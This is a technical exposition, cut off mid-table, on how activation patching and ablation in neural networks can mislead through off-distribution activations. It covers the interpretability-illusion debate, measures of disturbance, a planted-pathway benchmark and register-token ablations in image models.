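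Testing an intervention in one set of contexts can also miss a hidden pathway that becomes active in others. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an additional signal from the context. With the signal below 0.75, the first patched activation still produced A. At 0.9 it produced C, although no natural activation would do so at that level.

Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. A change in the null space of $W$ doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can mislead a researcher studying what each weight contributes, because the separate products change even though their sum does not. To show that a direction has no effect, a researcher must push activations along it, even if the network would never produce the resulting activations on its own. If an ablation puts the network in a state it can't handle,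 the resulting loss still matters to an engineer who plans to delete the head, but a researcher can't attribute that loss to missing content.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

The best-known example of pernicious divergence comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied patches along a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1. The patch replaces the amount of $v$ in the current activation with the amount in an activation from another input:

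$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h\big)\,v$$

The part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. If the output changes as it would for an input with a different feature, a researcher may conclude that $v$ encodes that feature.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input $x$. The network computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and then outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first entry of $h$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

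Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The current activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
2. The amounts of $v$ in them are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. They differ only because the first coordinate differs.
3. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, times $v$, which is (2, 2, 0).
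4. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is what the network would have produced for an input of 5, but the patch did not change the coordinate that carries the input. Instead, the patch activated the dormant coordinate through the variation in the ignored one. Patching either of these two coordinates alone would not have changed the output.

All natural activations of this network lie on the line (x, 0, x). The patch moved the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which is off the line and 2.83 away. Replacing the whole activation with (5, 0, 5) would have moved it twice as far, by 5.66, but kept it on the line.

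Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, to make the model output the wrong name. They used DAS to search for one direction that encodes the order of the names in the feed-forward layer of block 8, and another in the residual stream just after that block. Earlier work had found that this feed-forward layer contributes little to the task, whereas the residual stream carries the position signal from one group of heads to another. They then split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that does not. Every direction in the residual stream can affect later layers, so there they defined the second part as the one that does not affect the queries of three important heads.

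| What they patched | Fall in the log-odds of the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the layer's output depends on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the three heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
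| Only the ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The log-odds measure how much more likely the model makes the right name than the wrong one, and a fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the wrong name becomes more likely. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part hardly changes the effect. In the feed-forward layer, the effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly raises the log-odds.

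Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion, but they acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two sets of directions that both carry the position of the names and normally cancel out. Patching along one direction would disturb this balance, while patching the whole layer would preserve it. They consider this unlikely because strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly. Their best argument is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which can't contain a mechanism that the model learned for the task.

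### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that natural activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that have no effect on the next layer. They conclude that an explanation can be sound even if a large part of its direction has no such effect.

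Wu and colleagues try to show this with the copying network. The third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the input, corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). This direction splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 along the part that affects the output, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test would reject the correct direction.

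This calculation doesn't support their objection. A patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. With the vector rescaled, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does the illusory one. The network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the ignored part from any direction that affects the output leaves the same vector after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish correct directions from illusory ones in the example that introduced the illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their example are artificial, because rotating the three coordinates makes the illusory direction the correct one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

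Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the evidence from real models. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They argue that log-odds can fall sharply when nothing of interest happens. For example, if the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%. But GPT-2 small is far from such even odds. It favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% fall in log-odds would bring that to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components share this task, and three with such an effect would together change the answer.

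Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair need only produce one answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general. This objection weakens the experiment as evidence about how models store facts, but it weakens the warning about the illusion less, because a researcher who fits a direction this way will still find that it works.

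The two groups agree that such directions exist but disagree about what they mean. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) examined the separate question of how often ordinary interventions depend on unnatural activity. They found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in unmodified language models depended mainly on later neurons leaving their natural range, though their check could hardly detect unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

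### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose to reduce divergence during the search for a direction. For each intervention, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the feature values the intervention is meant to produce. The average of these is the counterfactual latent vector, $h_{CL}$. They then add a term to the DAS objective that penalises the distance between the patched activation $\hat{h}$ and this average:

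$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert\hat{h}\rVert\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert}$$

The counterfactual latent loss has two parts. The first is small when the two vectors are close, and the second uses cosine similarity to favor vectors that point the same way. A weight sets how much this loss counts relative to producing the right answer.

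In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance while the patches still produced the intended answers as often as before. Grant and colleagues also tried a modified version of the loss on a small classifier with ten classes and artificial activations, where they knew which directions mattered. The earth mover's distance along those directions was 0.032 when they trained DAS only to produce the right answers and 0.007 when they trained it only with the modified loss. Accuracy was above 99% both times.

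With the modified loss, the search also found directions that worked better on classes left out of it. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on such classes tended to be lower when the distance was greater, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in that accuracy. The runs used three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this relationship.

Liu and Chen observe that the loss shrinks divergence in general and doesn't target the pernicious part. It also pulls activations towards an average, and the three-unit network shows that an average can behave unlike any natural activation. The method would be difficult to apply to ablation because it needs examples of the state that the intervention should produce. Natural inputs provide no examples of a network with one attention head removed processing a picture of a dog.

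### Why a loss is weaker evidence than a specific answer

Researchers judge a patch by whether it produces a particular new answer, and an ablation by how much performance falls. Suppose an intervention disrupts an ImageNet classifier so badly that it guesses at random among the 1,000 classes. A patch meant to change "beagle" into "teapot" would succeed once in a thousand attempts, and the researcher would conclude that it had failed. An ablation that did the same to the DINOv3 classifier would lower its accuracy from 62.0% to 0.1%, and the researcher might conclude that the ablated component was indispensable.

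A patch can still mislead, but only if the unnatural activation pushes the output towards one particular answer. In the copying network, this required an ignored direction and a dormant one to combine in the right proportions. Makelov and colleagues found such a combination in GPT-2 because their search selected for any direction with the desired effect. An ablation can produce a misleading loss without a search or such a coincidence, because there are far more ways to spoil an answer than to change it to a chosen alternative.

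The advantage of patching depends on how strictly researchers measure success. If they record only the log-odds between two names, a disturbance that removes the model's preference between them lowers the log-odds by 100%. Disruption alone could therefore explain the 46.7% fall from patching the feed-forward layer, but not the 140.7% fall from patching the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had further evidence that their feed-forward patch did something specific. Before the patch, the layer's output along the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive differed only slightly between the two orders of names. Afterwards the difference was large and reversed. Few ablation studies can offer such evidence, because a loss of accuracy has no direction to check.

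Liu and Chen note that a related problem affects methods that remove parts of the input, where the debate is older. Researchers blanked out some of an image's pixels and measured the fall in accuracy to learn which ones a classifier relies on. Critics objected that images with holes are unlike the training images, so the holes themselves might cause the fall. One remedy was to blank out the same pixels in the training images and retrain the classifier, so that it was trained on images with holes. But a retrained classifier can learn to use whatever is left, as DETR did when its developers trained it without encoder blocks, so the result no longer describes the original network. Other researchers called the distortion from blanking out pixels "missingness bias". A black square has its own shape and colour, which may push a classifier towards some classes over others.

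## Measuring how much an intervention disturbed the network

An ablation can lower performance because it removes content, because it moves the activation a long way, or because it leaves the network in a state that no natural input produces. To separate these causes, researchers need to measure how far the activation moved and how unusual the result is. They can compare the altered activation with the original or with a sample of natural activations, and they can measure at the edited site or in later layers.

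### Length and angle

The simplest measure is the relative length of the perturbation, $r = \lVert\Delta\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$. Its value depends on which vector is used as $x$. Zeroing a component's output always gives $r = 1$ relative to that output. If the output has length 2 and the residual stream has length 20, the same ablation gives $r = 0.1$ relative to the stream. The second value is usually more informative because later blocks read the stream.

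Relative length does not show which way the activation moved. Two other measures describe this. The norm ratio $\nu$ compares the lengths of the vector before and after the change, and cosine similarity compares the directions:

$$\nu = \frac{\lVert x+\Delta\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{x\cdot(x+\Delta)}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x+\Delta\rVert}$$

By the law of cosines, the norm ratio and the cosine together give the relative length:

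$$r^2 = 1 + \nu^2 - 2\nu\cos\theta$$

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given vector. For an exactly perpendicular perturbation, $x\cdot\Delta = 0$, so the numerator of the cosine is $\lVert x\rVert^2$. By Pythagoras, $\lVert x+\Delta\rVert = \lVert x\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Dividing gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

| Change to the vector | Relative length | Norm ratio | Cosine |
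|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular perturbation | 0.3 | 1.044 | 0.958 |
| Perpendicular perturbation | 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Halving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rotation by 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Rescaling a vector by any positive number leaves the cosine at 1, so a researcher who reports only the cosine would miss an intervention that doubled every activation. Cosines near 1 are also easy to misread, because a perpendicular perturbation 14% as long as the original vector gives a cosine of 0.99, which could be mistaken for a 1% change. If the intervention replaces the vector with zeros, the cosine at that site is undefined, because a zero vector has no direction.

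### Distance from natural activations

Unlike these three measures, the nearest-neighbour distance depends on which activations the network normally produces. A researcher collects a sample of natural activations and measures how far the altered activation is from the closest one. The result depends on the size of the sample, and the measure treats every direction alike, although natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

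The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this variation, using the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the natural activations:

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose natural activations vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An activation one unit from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.1 if it is displaced in the first direction and 10 if it is displaced in the second. Computing this distance requires the inverse of $\Sigma$. A sample of a few thousand activations may be too small to determine that inverse when each activation has thousands of entries. Liu and Chen, whose test of these measures is described later in this section, therefore compute the distance from the 200 directions of greatest variation and add a term for the rest of the activation.

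The Mahalanobis distance works well when the natural activations form a single oval cloud. It fails on the earlier circle of activations with radius 10, because the circle's centre is the mean and so has a distance of zero. The centre therefore looks more typical than any natural activation, even though all of them are at least 10 units away. A third method, local PCA, fits a flat surface to the natural activations nearest to the altered one and measures how far the altered activation is from that surface.

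All of these distances can be large even when the change is harmless. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each distance's threshold low enough to flag 90% of the interventions that worked through a planted pathway. At those thresholds, the distances also flagged 93–100% of changes in directions that the next layer ignores.

### Measures taken downstream

A researcher can apply the same measures to a later layer, or compare other quantities that the network computes after the change. One is the attention pattern, the set of weights that a head gives to the tokens. Attention divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original weights $p$ and the new weights $q$. It compares both with their average $m$:

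$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

The divergence is zero when the two patterns are identical. If they have no token in common, $m_i$ is half of whichever of $p_i$ and $q_i$ is positive, so every logarithm is $\ln 2$ and the divergence reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

In the earlier example, three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an intervention raises the third score to 2.

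| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before, $p$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Weight after, $q$ | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| Average, $m$ | 0.544 | 0.200 | 0.256 |

The first sum is 0.089 and the second is 0.065, so the divergence is half their total, 0.077, or 11% of the maximum. For comparison, Parodi and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.18 in the last layer of DINOv3 after zeroing the registers, and 0.001 after replacing them with their means.

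Attention divergence depends only on the attention weights, not on the value vectors the head moves with them. If the three tokens had the same value vector, the head's output would be the same before and after the intervention. An intervention that changes a token's value vector but not its key changes the output while the divergence stays at zero. Researchers average the divergence over heads and tokens, which can hide a large change in one head.

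The furthest downstream measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's probabilities for each possible output, $p$, and those after the intervention, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence has no upper limit and does not measure whether the answer changed. If a model with two possible answers goes from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23 nats and the preferred answer stays the same. A change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 reverses the preference, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

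Attention patterns were an early sign that an intervention had taken a language model off its usual distribution. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting an indirect object identification prompt for GPT-2 small. They either added noise to the repeated name or replaced it with the other name, which produces an ordinary sentence with the opposite answer. With noise, patching suggested that one first-layer head hurt performance, although earlier research had found that it helps. On intact sentences this head attends from the second mention of a name to the first, but noise largely removed this pattern. Zhang and Nanda offered this as tentative evidence that noise had broken the model's usual mechanism.

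Zhang and Nanda's other corruption, swapping the repeated name, shows why a changed attention pattern isn't enough to establish this. On intact sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After the swap, these heads worked as before but attended to the other name. The attention divergence would have been substantial because a large share of the attention had moved to a different token, yet the model was processing an ordinary sentence normally.

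### Changes of equal length and unequal effect

Relative length would be a complete measure of disturbance if perturbations of equal length did equal damage. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this in Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers. They moved each activation $h$ by a fixed distance $d$ in two ways. One kept its direction and multiplied its length by $1 \pm d/\lVert h\rVert$. The other kept its length and rotated it in a random direction by the angle

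$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

Activations in the layers that Vardhan and Teja edited were typically 15 to 25 units long. Moving an activation of length 20 by 5 units either changes its length by a quarter or rotates it by about 14°. They applied the change to every token in each of layers 8 to 15, then measured the increase in loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and the intact model's loss was 4.107.

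| Distance moved | Loss added by changing length | Loss added by changing angle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

A small change in angle did up to 42.9 times as much damage as a change in length of the same distance. The ratio falls as the distance grows, partly because the rotated model is already performing almost as badly as it can.

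Layer normalisation partly explains the difference. It removes the overall scale, so changing only the stream's length leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The stream keeps its new length, however, so what the next block adds makes up a larger or smaller share of the total. A change of length therefore alters the stream's direction only gradually, whereas a rotation reaches the next layer in full.

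On grammar, the result was the opposite. Vardhan and Teja tested the model on 200 pairs of sentences, one with the correct verb form ("The dogs run") and one without ("The dogs runs"). The intact model assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in 89.5% of pairs. At a distance of 5, changing the length lowered this by 20.4 percentage points and changing the angle lowered it by 1.6, even though the angle changes had raised the loss from 4.1 to 7.9. The test depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable, so a disturbance can make both much less probable without affecting the score.

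Vardhan and Teja suggest that a vector's length carries information about grammatical structure, because longer vectors tended to belong to words deeper in a sentence's parse tree. But the correlation was only 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variance. Changing the lengths reduced the correlation to 0.036, but random changes in length would be expected to reduce it whether or not the model uses it.

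The comparison also depends on the model. The ratio was larger in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, and OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, showed the same pattern for loss. In TinyLlama, changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the cause is TinyLlama's normalisation, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. But RMSNorm also removes the overall scale, so it should protect the next layer from changes of length in the same way. Another possibility is that TinyLlama's activations are shorter, which would make the same distance a much larger relative change. Matching the distances relative to activation length would control for this.

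A second comparison found an even larger gap between the effects of changing direction and changing length, but the two changes also differed in size. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied ten instruction-tuned language models. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and the directions in which activations varied most between prompts, then altered the large remainder. Shuffling the remainder's coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length, changed the output by a KL divergence of 2.846 on average. Halving its length changed the output by 0.047, about 60 times less. But shuffling moves the remainder by about √2 times its own length, while halving moves it by only 0.5 times. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the larger move alone would make shuffling about 8 times as damaging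 as halving, which accounts for part of the 60-fold difference.

### A check at two positions

Researchers can use these measures to argue that an intervention did not simply disrupt the network. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where a language model forms the confidence it expresses in phrases such as "Almost certain". They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's own answer, and a request to rate that answer. They hypothesized that the model forms its confidence at the line break directly after the answer, before it reads the request.

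To test this, they replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. Then they restored the original activation at one position in layer 25. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%.

If the patch at the line break had worked only by disturbing the model, a similar disturbance at the next token should have had a similar effect. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the altered and original activations at both positions. As a baseline, they compared natural activations from different questions. In 90% of natural pairs, the cosine was above roughly 0.998 and the norm ratio was between 0.90 and about 1.10. The relative lengths in the table are calculated from rounded cosines and norm ratios, so they are approximate.

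| Intervention in layer 25 | Position | Cosine | Norm ratio | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Line break | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Patching | Next token | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Mean ablation | Line break | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.04 |
| Mean ablation | Next token | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| Strong steering towards high confidence | Line break | 0.992 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Strong steering towards high confidence | Next token | 0.995 | 1.10 | 0.14 |

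The comparison supports their conclusion. The patch at the line break was perhaps one and a half times as long as the one at the next token, too small a difference to explain why only one of them worked. The line-break patch also moved the model's rating partway back to its original level, which a general disruption would be unlikely to do.

Their broader claim that all the interventions stayed well within the natural range is weaker. Steering adds a vector pointing from low-confidence activations towards high-confidence ones. At the higher of the two strengths they checked, the cosines were 0.992 to 0.995, below the range that contained 90% of natural pairs.

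The distance between natural pairs is also a lenient standard for mean ablation. On the circle of radius 10, mean ablation moves every activation 10 units to the centre, while two random natural activations are 12.7 units apart on average. The centre would therefore pass the test even though it is far from every natural activation.

The natural pairs have such high cosines because the activations at each position share a large constant part. Mean ablation at the line break removed everything specific to the question and answer and disrupted the confidence ratings, yet the cosine was still 0.999. A cosine near 1 is therefore no evidence that an intervention removed little content. A more useful measure is $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ divided by $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, the typical distance of a natural activation from the mean. On this scale, a mean ablation has a typical size of 1 at every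 position, however large the constant part is.

### Whether distance reveals a misleading intervention

The distance between an activation and natural ones might reveal that an intervention works through a hidden pathway. We can't check this in a real network because nobody knows which successes are misleading. Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

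A planted unit reads the input of a later feed-forward layer along a direction $u$ and outputs

$$a = \max(0,\; u\cdot h - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot h$ on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is inactive on all of those prompts and the model behaves as it did before. If that highest value was 4 and the natural standard deviation was 1, $b$ would be between 4.05 and 4.8. An intervention that pushes $u\cdot h$ past $b$ activates the unit, which then favours one of the two possible answers.

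Each test configuration had 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention could trigger them by pushing a natural change too far. The other half read directions in which natural activations hardly vary. The pathways also came in four kinds, according to how they affected the answer:

- Silent pathways used new units with their own effect on the output.
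- Hijacking pathways drove one of the model's existing neurons.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unnatural.

The prompts came in pairs that differed in one respect. In one task, the model chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen changed the residual stream at one token to make the model give the answer for the other prompt in the pair. They used full patches, mean differences of varying strength, and directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS). They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. After each one, they switched off the planted pathways and checked the answer again. If a successful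 intervention no longer produced the intended answer, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Their explanation is that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small push, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

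Distance was more informative across all interventions, including those that failed to change the answer. For this full set, Liu and Chen asked whether the planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer, and local PCA scored 0.53 to 0.84. This may be the more relevant result for ablation, because ablation researchers don't select interventions that produce a particular answer. It suggests that activations far from natural ones are more likely to set off unusual computation, but most of these scores are too low to identify individual cases reliably.

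Liu and Chen's own test looks downstream. For every later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, a step they call clamping. If $M$ is the log-odds between the two answers after the intervention and $M_c$ is its value with clamping, the score is

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\;\operatorname{sign}(M)\,(M - M_c)\big)}{\text{median natural }|M|}$$

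HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If clamping lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1, and they are typically 3 on natural prompts, the score is 3/3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range contributed as much to the log-odds as a typical natural preference.

The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two tasks. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of their natural range.

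| Measure | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance at the edited site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the edited site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Unusual activity downstream | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

For visible pathways, clamping did better than measuring how unusual the downstream activity was, because it tests whether the answer depends on that activity. These high scores are less impressive than they look because the pathways had exactly the property that clamping detects. For silent pathways, clamping is almost the same as switching off the planted units, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these results as a sanity check.

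Clamping mostly failed on in-range pathways, which are the real test. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and on GPT-2 it scored 0.94 for verbs but 0.54 for gender. Projecting each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On Qwen's gender task, no measure in the table scored above 0.55.

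The benchmark also showed that optimising an intervention selects for such pathways. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task relied mainly on those pathways. When they added a penalty for unusual downstream activity to the search in GPT-2, this share fell from nearly all to under 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

In unmodified models, successful standard interventions had almost never depended on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen also ran the search on these models with the direction that DAS normally finds and the main directions of variation excluded, so that it had to find another route. It often found one in Pythia-6.9B, but none of the 2,232 successes there had a clamping score above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, with up to four main directions excluded, about 30% of the successes on the verb task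 scored above 1 (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another). These may be natural examples of misleading interventions, but Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because later layers can react to the clamping itself and make the answer look more dependent on unusual activity than it is.

In a control with the same cut-off of 1, the test caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. Unnatural combinations of ordinary values could therefore be common in unmodified models despite the low rates found there.

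The individual scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and one AUROC changed by 0.21. They base their conclusions on averages over many configurations.

Clamping measures how much of a particular answer depends on unnatural activity, so it would need some changes to work for ablation. A researcher could ablate a component, hold the later neurons within their natural ranges, and see whether performance returns. If it does, unusual downstream activity probably caused part of the loss. Even if it doesn't, the loss could still come from an unnatural combination of values that are each normal on their own.

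### Why downstream disturbance cannot show the cause

The size of a disturbance can differ widely between the edited site and points downstream. Early in the network, Guda rotated the part of the activation that lay in about four directions along which prompts differed most, leaving it more than 90° from its original direction. In the seven models whose tokens all pass through the same feed-forward networks, this part was back within 2° of that direction near the output. Vardhan and Teja found that the disturbance grew. They initially moved activations by 5 units, either by rotating them or by changing their length. By the last layer, the rotated activations were 123.8 units from their original values, and those with a changed length were 38.9 units away.

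Some of that growth comes from repeating the change in eight layers, since eight independent steps of 5 units add up to about 14. At the last of the eight layers, the rotated activations had moved 35.9 units and those changed in length had moved 12.7, so the network had amplified the rotations but not the changes in length.

It is tempting to conclude that a large downstream disturbance explains why an ablation did so much damage. But the output depends on the same downstream activations. For a small perturbation, let the matrix $J$ describe how a change at the edited site affects a later layer, and let $K$ describe how a change at that layer affects the output:

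$$\text{downstream disturbance} \approx \lVert J\Delta\rVert, \qquad \text{change in output} \approx KJ\Delta$$

Both expressions contain $J\Delta$, so an intervention that greatly changes the output must also change the later layer, whatever the reason for the change. If one name is replaced with another and the model answers accordingly, attention and later activations change because the content changed. Adding noise that the model cannot handle changes them too. In both cases the downstream disturbance rises with the damage, and the relationship is stronger when the disturbance is measured nearer the output. Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing the registers lowered the cosine similarity of the final patch features to 0.58. This was partly another measurement of the same damage, because the tasks that suffered use the model's final features.

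The length of $\Delta$ at the edited site does not depend on how the network reacts. A researcher can therefore compare the damage from two perturbations of equal length there, one that removes the content and one that doesn't. Matching the size of their downstream disturbances instead would remove much of the difference the experiment was meant to find, because if later layers use the content, removing it contributes to that disturbance.

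## Register tokens: a large effect that plausible replacements remove

In their study of register tokens, Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing the registers caused large losses, but replacing them with their means or with either of two other substitutes that resemble natural registers did not. They did not compare perturbations of equal length, so their results do not show why zeroing does so much harm.

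### Why image models have registers

Large image transformers trained without labels tend to produce a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors, usually in areas with little detail, such as sky. These tokens clutter attention maps and hurt performance on tasks that depend on individual patches. Darcet and colleagues argued that the model stores information about the whole picture in these patches because its one summary token has too little room. They introduced registers, a few extra tokens included in training, and the long vectors disappeared from the patches. Baxevanakis and three co-authors (2026) repeated these experiments on several model families and confirmed several of the claims, but found that some do not hold for every model.

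Another result raised doubts about whether the registers' learned content matters. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to add registers to an already trained model by activating certain neurons at the positions of new, untrained tokens. These models performed about as well as models trained with registers on classification, segmentation and depth prediction. But a model trained with registers might still depend on their content, and Parodi and colleagues tested this.

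### Four tasks and three replacements

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image models from Meta. During training, one copy of the network learns to match the outputs of a second, slowly changing copy. Parodi and colleagues tested the original DINOv2, which has no registers, a later version of DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. They tested each model in two sizes, with about 21 million and 86 million parameters. The numbers below are for the smaller size unless stated otherwise.

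They kept the models' weights fixed and measured performance on four tasks:

- Classification: the linear classifier for ImageNet photographs reads the summary token. It had 40,000 training images and 10,000 test images.
- Retrieval: given one altered copy of a picture, find the other altered copy among 2,000 pictures by comparing summary tokens.
- Correspondence: given a patch in one altered copy, find the patch that shows the same spot in the other. A match counts if it is at most one patch away.
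- Segmentation: a linear classifier assigns each patch to one of 21 classes. The score for a class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, and the final score is the average over classes.

Parodi and colleagues overwrote the registers after every block, so later blocks could not rebuild them from the image. They used zeros and three other replacements. The first was the average register activation at each layer, taken over 5,000 images. The second was random noise, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution that matched that entry's mean and variance at that layer. The third was the registers of other images in the same batch, reshuffled at every layer.

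| Registers replaced by | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Correspondence, DINOv2 | Correspondence, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 78.9% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
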